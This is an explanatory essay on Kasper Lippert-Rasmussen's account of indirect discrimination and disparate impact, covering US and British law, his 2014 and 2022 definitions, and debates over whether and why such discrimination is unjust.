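# Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen on indirect discrimination and disparate impact

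## What indirect discrimination is, in law and in Lippert-Rasmussen's definition

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen is a political philosopher at Aarhus University in Denmark who has written on discrimination since the 2000s. He argues that a neutral rule is not unjust merely because it disadvantages a group, such as women or an ethnic minority. Such a rule may still be unjust in a particular case, and there may be good grounds to forbid it by law.

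In law, indirect discrimination occurs when a rule disproportionately disadvantages a group without targeting the group or being meant to harm it. American lawyers call the unequal effects disparate impact. Direct discrimination, which they call disparate treatment, is treating people worse because they are members of a group, as when an employer turns applicants away for being black.

The idea entered US law through *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. Duke Power, an electricity company, required everyone seeking a job or transfer to have a high-school education and a satisfactory score on the same aptitude test. But black applicants had gone to segregated schools, and the two requirements excluded them at a much higher rate than whites, as Lippert-Rasmussen recounts in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust* (2014). The Court called such rules "fair in form, but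 discriminatory in operation". The company did not need either requirement to get satisfactory work, so it had to drop them.

According to Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen's *The Poverty Discrimination Puzzle* (2024), Duke Power had openly racist employment practices throughout the 1950s and introduced the new tests on the day the Civil Rights Act took effect. One may well suspect that the company intended to discriminate, but the ruling did not depend on intent, because the effect of the requirements was enough.

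In Britain, section 19 of the Equality Act 2010 defines indirect discrimination. It occurs when someone, such as an employer, applies a "provision, criterion or practice" to a person with a protected trait, meaning a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination, and four conditions are met. The employer also applies the rule, or would apply it, to people without the trait. The rule puts, or would put, people who share the trait at a particular disadvantage compared with others. It puts, or would put, the person complaining at that disadvantage. The employer cannot show that the rule is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". The protected traits are age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. The test does not require intention, and whoever applies the rule bears the burden of justifying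 it.

### Disparate impact in US law in 2026

Lippert-Rasmussen's 2014 article is wrong to say that the Supreme Court largely reversed *Griggs* in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better than black ones. It held that an employer may take such a step only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. This limited what employers may do to avoid disparate-impact claims, but the Court assumed that people could bring them. Congress had written the doctrine into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, in 1991, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) notes, and *Ricci* left the statute in place.

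The larger retreat came from the executive branch. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then told its staff to close most pending investigations based only on disparate impact. Complainants were to get letters allowing them to sue for themselves, according to Mondaq's *EEOC issues directive to close all pending charges alleging only disparate impact*.

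On June 9, 2026 the Justice Department went further and issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional, arguing that they press employers to discriminate by race. On the Department's reading, an employer need only show that a hiring practice is reasonable, useful or helps serve a valid business purpose, while the complainant must prove that the specific practice directly caused the unequal outcome and name an alternative that would work equally well for the employer with less unequal results. But the opinion does not amend Title VII or bind the courts, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out.

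Title VI of the same Act, which covers bodies that receive federal money, was easier to change because its disparate-impact standard was in agencies' own regulations. The Justice Department removed the standard from its Title VI rules without taking public comment, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the departments of the Interior, Transportation, Agriculture and Labor followed between May and July 2026, each concluding that Title VI reaches only intentional discrimination. The Education Department dropped its rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule in which the health department did the same. Fourteen state attorneys general responded in September that they would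 keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, and the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) welcomed their position. So a worker in Griggs's position can still sue in 2026, but can no longer rely on the federal government to bring the case.

### The definition of 2014

A philosopher who wants to know whether indirect discrimination is unjust needs a definition that does not vary with the administration. Lippert-Rasmussen adapts one from the philosopher Andrew Altman. A policy, practice or act is indirectly discriminatory against a group if, and only if:

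1. it does not explicitly target members of the group, and nobody intends it to disadvantage them (the no-intention condition);
2. it does disadvantage them (the disadvantage condition); and
3. the disadvantages are disproportionate (the disproportionality condition).

Each condition marks a difference from direct discrimination. The first is the core one, and it settles cases where someone uses a neutral rule to exclude a group. Suppose an employer who wants no women on the staff hires only people taller than 1.85 metres. On Lippert-Rasmussen's definition this is direct discrimination, because the employer chose the rule to keep women out, even though the rule mentions only height and the exclusion is indirect in the everyday sense. Cossette-Lefebvre (2020), in *Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, also classes the literacy tests that kept African Americans from voting in the Jim Crow era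 as direct discrimination, because their neutral wording served a racist aim.

Thomsen's *Stealing Bread and Sleeping Beneath Bridges* (2015) describes a factory whose new owner installs assembly belts that raise productivity somewhat but can only be worked by people at least 175 centimetres tall, and then fires everyone shorter. If men average 180 centimetres and women 165, with an ordinary spread, about 92 per cent of women and 24 per cent of men are too short. The owner isn't trying to exclude women, yet nearly all of them lose their jobs. The concept of indirect discrimination is meant to cover this sort of case. On this definition, two employers could post the same height rule, with the same effect on women, and one would discriminate directly and the other indirectly. It also follows that if Duke Power did adopt its tests to keep black workers out, the most famous case of indirect discrimination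 was in fact direct discrimination.

The disadvantage condition makes indirect discrimination depend on results. A neutral rule that ended up harming nobody in the group could not count as indirect discrimination, since there would be nothing to object to. Direct discrimination does not depend on results, as Lippert-Rasmussen shows with a homophobic employer who picks a straight applicant over a better qualified gay one. The straight applicant then withdraws, and the employer has to offer the gay applicant the job. The gay applicant ends up no worse off, but he still suffered direct discrimination because the employer initially turned him down for his sexuality. Some would call this a failed attempt at discrimination, a view Lippert-Rasmussen sets aside.

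For the third condition, he imagines a country with a conservative, sexist majority that will slide into civil war unless the established church refuses to appoint women to religious office. Avoiding the war matters more morally than equality in church appointments, so the church has a good reason to turn women away, but it still discriminates directly against them. If a neutral appointment rule had the same effect on women and also prevented the war, the harm to women would not be disproportionate to the good achieved, so the rule would not be discriminatory under the 2014 definition.

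To judge whether a rule is proportionate, Lippert-Rasmussen weighs the harm to the group against the good the rule actually does, whatever its makers intended, so he finds the Equality Act's phrase "legitimate aim" misleading. Suppose Duke Power had needed its high-school requirement to stay in business, but had adopted it in the false belief that it would promote harmony among senior staff. The requirement would still be proportionate, because dropping it would have ruined the company. He also thinks that the moral assessment, unlike the legal one, must include effects on society at large. A university admissions test might reduce the university's research output and donations, yet make society more tolerant and culturally richer. A court may have good reason to ignore such effects, since companies could otherwise hardly tell in advance whether they were breaking the law.

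### The version of 2022

Eight years later, in *Why ‘Indirect Discrimination’ Is a Useful Legal but Not a Useful Moral Concept* (2022), Lippert-Rasmussen restates the definition with four conditions. He keeps disadvantage and disproportionality, but now requires that the policy "does not reflect an objectionable mental state" regarding the group's members, and that the group be socially salient.

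The first change widens the range of attitudes that exclude a case from indirect discrimination. Legislators can give no weight to the interests of the poor without intending to harm them. Their neutral law could be indirect discrimination under the 2014 wording but not under the 2022 wording, if such disregard is an objectionable mental state. The new wording also drops the reference to explicit targeting. Taken literally, it means that a rule that names women but reflects no ill will or disregard towards them now meets the first condition, which is odd in a definition of *indirect* discrimination.

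The second change restores the requirement that the group be socially salient, which Lippert-Rasmussen had left out in 2014 because it concerns discrimination of every kind. In his 2013 book *Born Free and Equal?* he calls a group socially salient if perceived membership of it matters to how people interact across a wide range of social contexts. Groups defined by sex, race or religion clearly meet this condition, while those defined by eye colour do not. Cossette-Lefebvre reports his example of a single employer who prefers applicants with green eyes: the preference may be wrong, but we may hesitate to call it discrimination because it is a private quirk and unlikely to do its victims serious harm.

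### Two disputes about the definition

Suppose a fire service requires recruits to carry a heavy load up a ladder, the job really demands it, and more women than men fail. Under the 2014 definition, this is not indirect discrimination, not even a justified form of it, because the disadvantage is proportionate. Section 19 of the Equality Act gives the same result. Cossette-Lefebvre agrees and includes "unjustifiably" in his own definition. He says that if an employer cannot avoid a practice and its purpose is legitimate, the harm to a group may be a misfortune but should not count as indirect discrimination.

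Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen also define indirect discrimination as disadvantage that "cannot be justified as a proportional means to a legitimate end", yet a few pages earlier they describe market pricing as "justified indirect discrimination", which their definition rules out. The slip is easy to understand, because direct discrimination can be justified and still count as discrimination, as when a church keeps women out to prevent a war. Thomsen considers going further and making moral wrongness part of the definition of indirect discrimination. He finds the addition plausible and helpful, but concludes that the new problems it brings may outweigh the benefits.

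The choice between these two ways of speaking makes little practical difference, because the same rules are permissible under both. It matters more in philosophy. If "indirect discrimination" means an unjust neutral rule, then indirect discrimination is unjust by definition, and the only question left is which rules count as indirect discrimination. Lippert-Rasmussen sets this moralised concept aside so that he can ask whether disproportionate disadvantage is unjust as such. His disproportionality condition does involve a moral weighing, but a rule's failing it does not by definition mean that anyone has suffered an injustice.

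The other dispute is about whether indirect discrimination depends on direct discrimination. In *Born Free and Equal?* Lippert-Rasmussen added a requirement that neither later definition contains: the group must have suffered direct discrimination, in the past or now, and the indirect discrimination must be "suitably related" to it. *Griggs* meets this requirement, since segregated schooling explains why black applicants failed the test. His argument, as Cossette-Lefebvre sets it out, starts from an imagined society where sex discrimination has never occurred. People there receive numbers at random. Those with even numbers fare worse, and by coincidence most of them are women. If every inequality between socially salient groups counted as indirect discrimination, this would too, and the charge would lose its special force, because it ought to be worse, other things equal, to suffer from indirect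 discrimination than from bad luck in a draw.

Cossette-Lefebvre replies with a case from the legal scholar Oran Doyle. States criminalised anal sex and recognised only opposite-sex couples before people thought of sexual orientation as a social category. Doyle argues that this indirect discrimination therefore began before anyone could single out gay men as a group. Lippert-Rasmussen could answer that because gay men were not yet a socially salient group, the laws, however unfair, did not discriminate against them. Cossette-Lefebvre thinks this answer shows a fault in the idea of social salience, because it excludes discrimination that stops a group from becoming visible.

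The case is open to doubt, because laws against anal sex may never have been free of hostility towards the men they burdened. But plainer examples count against the historical requirement. The women in the factory lose their jobs because women are on average shorter than men, not because of earlier sexism, yet most people would still want the owner to justify the new belts. The lottery seems to show only that the disadvantage must not be a coincidence. Thomsen's own proposal meets that condition without referring to history. It defines indirect discrimination as equal treatment that disadvantages people *because of* their group membership.

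### Which groups count: the case of the poor

In 2014, Lippert-Rasmussen asked why lists of protected traits omit obesity and low income, even though many neutral rules plainly disadvantage people who are obese or have low incomes. Social salience does not explain the omission of low income, since few things shape social life as much as class.

Ten years later Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen posed the question as a puzzle with three premises. The first is that the law should forbid direct discrimination by race, caste and sex. The second is that, if so, it should also forbid direct discrimination by socioeconomic class. The third is that wherever the law should forbid direct discrimination based on a trait, it should also forbid indirect discrimination based on it. Together these entail that the law should forbid indirect discrimination against the poor.

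The first premise is not in dispute. To support the second, they describe a doctor who is curt with a patient in a scruffy jacket until the patient mentions that he is a university professor. The doctor then takes a closer look at his file. The poor, like racial minorities, face stigma and stereotypes (Americans have called both groups lazy and undeserving), and they have to consider other people's prejudices when deciding, for instance, whether to go to university. For the third premise, they point out that several leading theories of why discrimination should be illegal cover both kinds. A ban on direct discrimination alone would also be easy to evade, since an employer could reject people for their accent or address.

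This extension of the law would reach many practices, because much in an unequal society works to the disadvantage of the poor. Inheritance law lets wealthy families pass on their property, though a more redistributive tax would leave poorer people noticeably better off. Indian schools that leave eggs out of free midday meals do most harm to the poorest children, who are most at risk of malnutrition. Employers who value unpaid internships favour applicants who can afford to work for nothing. Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen argue that such practices would be hard to defend by the standards courts apply to sex or race. They quote the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, who observes that almost every employment practice has a disparate impact by class, so nearly all of them would have to pass a test of business necessity.

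One objection is that judges would be making economic policy, for which they have neither the mandate nor the expertise. Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen reply that this objection also applies, to some extent, to race, caste and sex. Because poverty is concentrated among racial minorities and oppressed castes, many policies that hurt the poor already indirectly discriminate by race or caste. So a slightly weaker version of the radical conclusion follows without any new protected trait.

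Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen find the cost to employers harder to answer. One could accept the cost, but it would be far greater than that of, say, the law on indirect sex discrimination. One could give up the prohibition on indirect discrimination against the poor, but then they would lose its protection precisely because their disadvantages are so deep. In a society where class affected people's skills less, the law would cost employers less and the case for it would be stronger. Or one could make all disparate impacts easier to justify, but that would leave women and racial minorities with less protection. They are not satisfied with any of these options and leave the puzzle unsolved.

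## Whether indirect discrimination is unjust as such

A practice is unjust as such if it is unjust because of features that every case of it has. Many writers assume that all discrimination is unjust in this sense. Lippert-Rasmussen quotes the philosopher Lena Halldenius, who holds that correctly calling an act discrimination also means calling it unfair. He doubts this for indirect discrimination, and asks which of the three conditions in his 2014 definition could make it unjust. The absence of any aim to exclude or harm the group cannot be what makes it unjust, because such an aim could only make a rule worse. Any injustice must therefore come from the disadvantage or from its being disproportionate. He attacks the modest claim that these features always count as some injustice, even if other considerations outweigh it.

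### Worse off in one good or worse off overall

Suppose humanities faculties select students with a language test that few immigrants pass. The immigrants go to law, medical and engineering schools instead, where they take more than their share of places, and they end up with better lives than everyone else. The test puts them at a local disadvantage, because they are worse off in one good, places in the humanities, but not at a global disadvantage, because they are better off overall.

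Many people think justice concerns overall shares of benefits and burdens. A high income, for instance, may be offset by long hours and little autonomy at work. If they are right, the test is not unjust to immigrants, though it may be wrong for other reasons. Yet it is the sort of rule people call indirectly discriminatory, since they usually look at one good at a time, such as women's share of professorships.

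For Lippert-Rasmussen, whether indirect discrimination is unjust as such depends on what "disadvantage" means. If it means local disadvantage, indirect discrimination is not unjust as such. If it means global disadvantage, it may be, but the concept is no longer the familiar one, because nobody could tell whether a hiring rule was indirectly discriminatory without knowing how the group fared in life as a whole. He suspects that people object to local disadvantages mainly when they think these add to a global one. That would explain why people seldom say that the rules on access to children after divorce indirectly discriminate against men.

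One might object that it would be odd for an employer to escape liability because the people she kept out happened to do well elsewhere, for reasons unrelated to her. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that employers' liability already depends on facts they do not control, at least if a group counts as disadvantaged because of its position in the whole job market rather than at one firm. This is a fair reply about liability. An immigrant who wanted to study literature may still resent a pointless test, but anyone else who failed it may resent it too.

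The political philosopher Michael Walzer offers a more general argument that disadvantage in one area can be unjust in itself. He holds that each good belongs to a sphere with its own standard of distribution, so medical care should go to those who need it and university places to those who merit them. On this view, having more of one good cannot make up for an unjust shortage of another.

Lippert-Rasmussen replies that complaints of indirect discrimination often concern only part of a sphere such as health care. Women might have worse outcomes than men for one disease even though health care as a whole was distributed according to need. He adds that if merit is the right standard for university places, a group can get fewer places without injustice. A follower of Walzer could still condemn a language test that had little to do with merit, but only because it rejected able applicants. The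 test would then wrong able non-immigrants who failed it as much as able immigrants who did.

### Group averages

A rule that disadvantages a group on average need not disadvantage most of its members. Suppose an employer selects senior managers with a test that rewards assertiveness, and women score lower than men on average. Some very assertive women get jobs they would otherwise have missed, and some unassertive men lose out. One could say that the test discriminates against unassertive people of both sexes.

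Lippert-Rasmussen thinks a different case is more worrying. He compares the benefits that men and women receive under two rules:

| | Rule I | Rule II |
|---|---|---|
| Best-off 5% of men | 490 | 100 |
| All other men | 90 | 100 |
| Average for men | 110 | 100 |
| Best-off 5% of women | 130 | 120 |
| All other women | 110 | 120 |
| Average for women | 111 | 120 |

Rule II lowers the average for men, so by that measure it disadvantages them, but 95 per cent of men are better off under it. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that it would be a mistake to call Rule II unjust to men, partly because the rule reduces the inequality between most men and most women.

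The numbers barely support this. Most women have 20 more than most men under both rules, so Rule II shrinks the gap only as a ratio, from 22 per cent to 20 per cent. It also increases the gap between the two averages from 1 to 20. Someone who cares about equality between the sexes could reasonably object to Rule II.

His other reason is much better. Rule II takes 390 from each of the richest men and gives 10 to each of the other men, who were the worst-off people under Rule I. The gap between the best-off and worst-off person falls from 400 to 20. If justice is chiefly about how badly off individuals are, Rule II is more just, even though it slightly lowers the overall average when there are as many men as women. The argument therefore depends on the premise that justice is about individuals. Lippert-Rasmussen accepts this premise, and finds it implausible that one should accept more inequality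 between individuals to reduce inequality between groups.

He concedes that such cases may be rare, because disadvantages tend to cluster, and that a political reformer can often ignore them. But fundamental principles of justice have to hold in unlikely cases too. The problem was present to a small degree even in *Griggs*, where black workers who had finished high school gained in one respect from Duke Power's rule, since it removed black competitors who had not.

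### Three ways to measure a group's disadvantage

A better measure than averages might avoid this problem. In *Er indirekte diskrimination uretfærdig?* ("Is indirect discrimination unjust?"), a 2023 article in the Danish journal *Politica*, Lippert-Rasmussen tried out three measures on a university department with equal numbers of men and women. The department awards 100 pay rises under neutral rules. Sixty go to men, who get 10,000 each, and forty to women, who get 100,000 each.

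Women receive 4 million of the 4.6 million paid out, so it seems wrong to say that the rules disadvantage them just because fewer women than men get a rise. Comparing average gains gives the more plausible result that women do better. But if the women's money goes to a few who already earn a great deal, while the men's money goes to many who earn little, it is far from obvious that the rules favour women, even if they gain more on average.

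Lippert-Rasmussen therefore considers a third measure, which weights benefits more heavily the worse off their recipients are, then compares the weighted benefits per person. This fits what many people believe about distributive justice, but it departs from ordinary usage. By this measure, an employer could give rises to more men than women, and larger ones on average, without disadvantaging women, provided the alternative would do less for badly paid individuals. He concludes that indirect discrimination might still be unjust in itself, but probably only if people revise their idea of which rules are indirectly discriminatory.

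It is also unclear which women to consider. Suppose a department hires the same proportion of its male and female applicants. Many well-qualified women never apply because they expect not to meet its requirements, though it would have hired them ahead of some of the people it took. The women it hires have such impressive careers that the publicity reduces prejudice against women elsewhere. In this case, female applicants have no complaint about their treatment, potential female applicants lose out, and women in general gain.

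Lippert-Rasmussen finds the same dilemma here as in the language test. People usually judge a hiring rule by its effect on actual or potential applicants. But someone who opposes indirect discrimination to reduce inequality between men and women should probably welcome this department's rules. If people judged rules by their effect on all women instead, the concept of indirect discrimination would serve that purpose, but few people would recognise it.

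Lippert-Rasmussen denies that these examples are too contrived to matter, because their central feature is common enough. Workplace rules that are hard on people caring for children, for example, may harm most women and some men while benefiting women without children. He also uses the examples only to work out what different definitions imply, not to elicit moral intuitions, which may be unreliable in strange situations.

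### The tall woman and the short man

The mismatch between groups and individuals also has practical consequences. Under a height rule like the one in Thomsen's factory, a tall woman keeps her job while a short man loses his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* calls it "unclear" whether either of them suffers indirect discrimination.

Lippert-Rasmussen's definition shows only that the rule discriminates against women as a group. The tall woman hardly seems a victim, since she has lost nothing and may face less competition. She also has no claim under British law, because section 19 of the Equality Act 2010 requires that the rule put the person complaining at the disadvantage. The short man, however, has lost exactly what the short women have lost. Since January 2024, section 19A of the Act has covered people who lack the protected trait but suffer "substantively the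 same disadvantage" as those who have it, so he has a claim if the employer cannot justify the rule.

Greece had a height rule of this kind, which required police candidates to be at least 1.70 metres tall. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice held that the rule indirectly discriminated against women, according to the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *CJEU in Kalliri*.

The short man's claim in Britain still depends on the effect on women. If the rule excluded men and women equally, and no other protected group did worse, he would have no case, though his loss would be the same. This somewhat supports Lippert-Rasmussen's focus on individuals. If the injustice lies in losing a job for no good reason, the short man suffers it as much as the short woman does, and the figures for each sex matter mainly because the employer then has to explain the rule.

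### Levelling down

The last of the 2014 challenges concerns what it means for a rule to disadvantage a group. On what Lippert-Rasmussen calls the relativised view, a rule does this if it widens the gap between that group and others. On the absolute view, it does so only if the group would have been better off without the rule.

He illustrates the difference with a company that recruits from equal numbers of English and Spanish speakers. If it hires the best-qualified applicants, it takes on 400 English speakers and 200 Spanish speakers. If it requires its recruits to mirror the population, it passes over some of the best applicants, does less well commercially and hires only 180 from each group. He stipulates these effects and that neither policy sends a demeaning message.

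Hiring by qualifications alone may discriminate indirectly against Spanish speakers on the relativised view, but not on the absolute view, because the representative policy would give them 20 fewer jobs. On the absolute view, the representative policy would be the discriminatory one, and it might even discriminate against both groups at once. Hardly anyone uses the term "indirect discrimination" that way. People who infer discrimination from a group's small share of jobs must have the relativised view in mind, since a small share does not show that the group would do better under another rule.

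But the relativised view is open to the levelling-down objection, which the philosopher Derek Parfit raised against strict egalitarianism. Strict egalitarians hold that it is unjust if some people are worse off than others. Suppose that half the population has 150 units of welfare and the other half 120, and that a reform reduces everyone to 100. A strict egalitarian must say that the reform makes things better in one respect. Parfit questions how it can, since it is better for nobody.

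Lippert-Rasmussen applies this to discrimination by supposing that the two halves are ethnic groups. With indirect discrimination they have 150 and 120, and without it both have 100. If the relative disadvantage is an injustice, ending it makes the world more just while harming everyone, including those discriminated against. Prioritarians, who think benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, avoid this result. For them every benefit has some value, so a loss for everyone is never an improvement.

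The example seems not to meet the disproportionality condition in Lippert-Rasmussen's own definition. If both groups are much better off with the rule, the good it does would seem to outweigh the gap it creates, in which case the rule is not indirectly discriminatory. Only someone who gave equality between groups enormous weight would call the disadvantage disproportionate. So a defender of the view that indirect discrimination is always unjust could still deny that the 120 group suffers any injustice. But she would have to explain why a gap that leaves nobody worse off should count against the rule at all.

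One of three other replies Lippert-Rasmussen considers is that the argument must contain a mistake, since it would equally show that direct discrimination is not unjust. He answers that an employer who rejects people because of their race treats them unfairly whatever the outcome, while a neutral test can be unjust only because of its results.

One might also object that ending indirect discrimination never in fact harms everyone. Lippert-Rasmussen responds that a claim about what is unjust *as such* must also hold in hypothetical cases, and that it would be very hard to show that such harm never occurs. But he grants that if ending indirect discrimination helps the people it disadvantages, that is a reason to end it.

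Lippert-Rasmussen argues that indirect discrimination does not always do symbolic harm, so symbolic harm cannot show that ending it always benefits someone. He cites the recruitment tests for the US Navy SEALs, which exclude elderly people without insulting them. This example is poorly chosen, because the job presumably requires such tests, just as a fire service needs its ladder test. In his better example, members of a group do not know that a rule disadvantages them, so it may do them no symbolic harm.

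Egalitarians also have answers to Parfit's levelling-down objection. Many people think it better, other things equal, that criminals get the punishment they deserve, even if it deters nobody and benefits nobody. If so, an outcome can be better in one respect without being better for anyone, and valuing equality in this way is no stranger than valuing desert. The philosopher Ingmar Persson argues that the objection also applies to prioritarians. They say that the world improves when a unit of welfare passes from a rich person to a poor one, but the poor person gains exactly what the rich person loses, so the extra value does not seem to be value for anybody. Some egalitarians say that equality matters only when it benefits someone, and others say that unjust inequality is itself bad for the worse off. Still others accept that levelling down is better in one respect, though worse on the whole,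 and say that they already knew this.

Lippert-Rasmussen does not think the levelling-down objection is decisive, and he rests his own conclusion on the language test and the group averages alone. His levelling-down argument is conditional and addressed to liberals who oppose indirect discrimination but think large inequalities can be just. He argues that they cannot hold both views, because indirect discrimination is unjust only if strict egalitarianism is true. This claim is too strong. As he notes himself, the objection applies to any view on which justice depends on how people's positions compare, including the view that nobody should be *much* worse off than others. A liberal could object only to large gaps, or only to gaps between races or sexes, without favouring equality in general, though she would still have to answer Parfit's objection.

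### A legal concept and not a moral one

In 2022 Lippert-Rasmussen extended the claim from injustice to moral wrongness, arguing that indirect discrimination is not wrong in itself, apart from its consequences. If it were, it would have to be because it disproportionately harms a group. He admits that disproportionately harming a group looks wrong in itself, but finds it hard to specify a kind of harm and a kind of disproportion that would support this.

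This shifts the burden of proof, though someone could still find the right specification. There is reason to expect difficulty, because a rule that does more harm than its benefits can justify is open to objection whoever bears the harm. Anyone who thinks indirect discrimination is a separate wrong has to explain what further wrong there is when the harm falls on women or an ethnic minority. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that the concept is useful in law but is not a distinct moral category. He says the law is an unreliable guide to what is morally wrong and is not supposed to be one.

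### What does not follow

Even if indirect discrimination is not unjust as such, many cases of it may be unjust because of their particular circumstances. Lippert-Rasmussen draws a comparison with employment contracts, which are not unjust as such, although many are unjust because the employer exploits the worker's vulnerability. Values other than justice are also at stake. Fraternity is hard to achieve in a society where some groups hardly ever hold the best-paid and most prestigious jobs, so it could be wrong to leave the rules as they are even if nobody suffered an injustice.

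A group's small share of some good does not by itself prove injustice. Admission rules at Ivy League universities give Asian Americans more than their numerical share of places, and so in one sense disadvantage everyone else, but few would call that unjust indirect discrimination. If it seems sound to infer injustice when African Americans have too few places, the cases must differ in some further way, and one should try to say how.

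The law may forbid indirect discrimination even if it is not wrong in itself. Jeremy Bentham defended what he called evidentiary offences, acts that the state punishes because they are signs of some other wrong. His example was selling goods from a renamed ship, which is harmless in itself but suggests theft. Lippert-Rasmussen adds the modern offence of carrying large sums of cash across a border. A neutral rule that keeps out one group might likewise be a sign of hidden prejudice, or of injustice elsewhere.

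The state can also use law simply as a means to a goal, such as equality between men and women. A ban is then justified if it serves that goal better than alternatives such as financial incentives or efforts to change social norms.

If legal moralism is true, and an act's wrongness is in itself a reason to forbid it, then Lippert-Rasmussen's conclusion removes one reason to ban indirect discrimination. In 2014 he made the narrower assumption that an act's injustice is a reason to forbid it, and on that assumption his conclusion weakens the case for a ban somewhat. By 2023 he was inclined to reject legal moralism. The law should forbid kidnapping, but perhaps only because a ban means fewer kidnappings. Many people likewise think that selling drugs is wrong but should be legal, because prohibition hardly reduces addiction and drives addicts to theft. He regards whether bans on indirect discrimination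 do enough good as an empirical question, and the answer may differ between forms of discrimination.

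## What makes indirect discrimination wrong when it is wrong

If indirect discrimination is not unjust as such, something about the particular case must explain why a rule like Duke Power's was wrong. Philosophers have mostly appealed to harm, to disrespect, or to the unequal standing of social groups. A more recent proposal is that people have a duty not to make earlier injustices worse. Each explanation has to account for neutral practices that involve no ill will, such as the use of assembly belts in Thomsen's factory that only tall people can work.

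### Harm

Lippert-Rasmussen argued in *Born Free and Equal?* that discrimination is wrong, when it is, largely because it makes people worse off. On this harm-based account, harm matters more if the victims are already badly off, and what they deserve also matters. Lippert-Rasmussen (2020) remarks in *Moreau on Discrimination* that when people complain of discrimination, they almost always complain at least partly of being worse off than they would otherwise have been.

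This account easily explains the factory case, because the belts harm the women whatever the owner's motive. Thomsen also appeals to harm to explain what is bad about indirect discrimination, at least when algorithms are involved. If harm is what matters, whether a practice is wrong depends heavily on the alternatives. Holm and Lippert-Rasmussen (2023), in *Discrimination, Fairness, and the Use of Algorithms*, report Thomsen's argument that using an algorithm that discriminates in a morally bad way may not be wrong, since human decision-makers are sometimes even worse.

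But the short men lose their jobs too, and harm gives no reason to treat their loss differently. In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson (2021) makes a similar point about concern for people who are already badly off. Such concern might count just as much against hiring criteria that favour the better educated. An employer might even do more good by keeping a test that excludes many black applicants and spending the savings on the very poorest people, who seldom come close to qualifying for the job.

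Lippert-Rasmussen can accept this, since he doubts that indirect discrimination is a separate moral category. But harm alone does not explain why the belts' effect on women is legally relevant.

### Disrespect

In *The Moral Seriousness of Indirect Discrimination*, the legal philosopher Sophia Moreau argues that indirect discrimination is not less serious than direct discrimination just because nobody means any harm, as many people assume. She compares two Canadian cases. When the Quebec Soccer Federation banned turbans on the field, critics accused it of racism. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police required officers to wear a Stetson hat with their dress uniform, which kept Sikhs out just as effectively, but hardly anyone questioned the officers' character. Moreau thinks the police were at fault because, even after Sikhs had pointed out the problem, the police cared more about the hat than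 about whether Sikhs could join.

Moreau finds the same failing in fire services whose fitness tests use standards originally set for men, when another test would measure fitness for the job just as well and let more women pass. One employer may know of the better test but not bother to change. Another may suspect that there is one and avoid finding out. A third may never have wondered, because he does not think of women as people he might hire. All three give women's interests too little weight, even if none of them dislikes women. Moreau calls this negligence, by which she means an unreasonable failure to take people's interests seriously and act accordingly.

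Direct discriminators, like indirect ones, often don't want to harm anyone. An employer who passes over young women because they might become pregnant and leave wants staff who will stay. Moreau concludes that direct and indirect discrimination usually involve the same fault.

One objection is that an employer might look carefully for a fairer test, miss one that exists, and still be liable, since reasonable care is no defence. Moreau replies that such cases are rare, because employers and public bodies have plenty of information about who gets excluded and why. When they do occur, the law may make the employer bear the burden for reasons of distributive justice, though she is not to blame. This is a sensible view of liability, but it implies that negligence does not explain every case in which a rule should change.

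Calling it negligent to give women's interests too little weight also presupposes a duty to give them more, but the philosophers John Gardner and Richard Arneson deny that employers owe anything to people as members of protected groups. Moreau answers that these groups have all suffered subordination, exclusion and lasting economic disadvantage, which could plausibly give rise to a special duty. She leaves open what grounds the duty, and mentions Lippert-Rasmussen's harm-based account as one possibility. If that account is right, the disrespect consists in ignoring a harm, and the harm explains most of why the discrimination is wrong.

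Moreau's account faces a further problem under Lippert-Rasmussen's 2022 definition, because negligent disregard looks like the kind of objectionable mental state that the definition rules out. If it is, the Mounties' hat rule would not be indirect discrimination, and her account would explain only cases that the definition excludes. Her cases do count under the 2014 wording.

### Social equality

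In her 2020 book *Faces of Inequality*, Moreau describes three ways discrimination can fail to treat people as equals. It can subordinate them, deprive them of basic goods, or restrict their freedom to decide how to live without having to treat traits such as their sex as a drawback. Subordination seems to fit neutral rules well, since such rules can keep a group in an inferior position whatever anyone intends.

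Lippert-Rasmussen objects that a bad social pattern does not automatically make each contribution to it wrong. Global warming is bad, but one passenger's flight to a workshop makes almost no difference to it, so some philosophers would say the flight wrongs nobody. He also asks about acts that express a system of subordination but weaken it, such as racial discrimination so outrageous that it helped discredit apartheid in its last days. The objection also applies to neutral rules, since a single firm's aptitude test may hardly affect the standing of black people in society, though it matters a great deal to the applicants it excludes.

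Eidelson avoids this difficulty because he does not try to identify a wrong done to the excluded applicant. In his 2015 book *Discrimination and Disrespect*, he argued that indirect discrimination is not properly discrimination. He sees the law against it as a way to reduce what he calls patterned inequality, in which the people who do badly in a society come disproportionately from one socially salient group.

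Inequality between social groups does more damage than the same amount of inequality spread at random. If black applicants have had worse schooling on average, employers will use race as a sign of poor skills. Black people who expect this have less reason to acquire the skills, so the stereotype becomes self-fulfilling. Segregated neighbourhoods and social networks concentrate the disadvantage, and stigma makes other people less willing to help. Eidelson contrasts the punitive American response to crack cocaine in black communities with the response to opioids in white ones.

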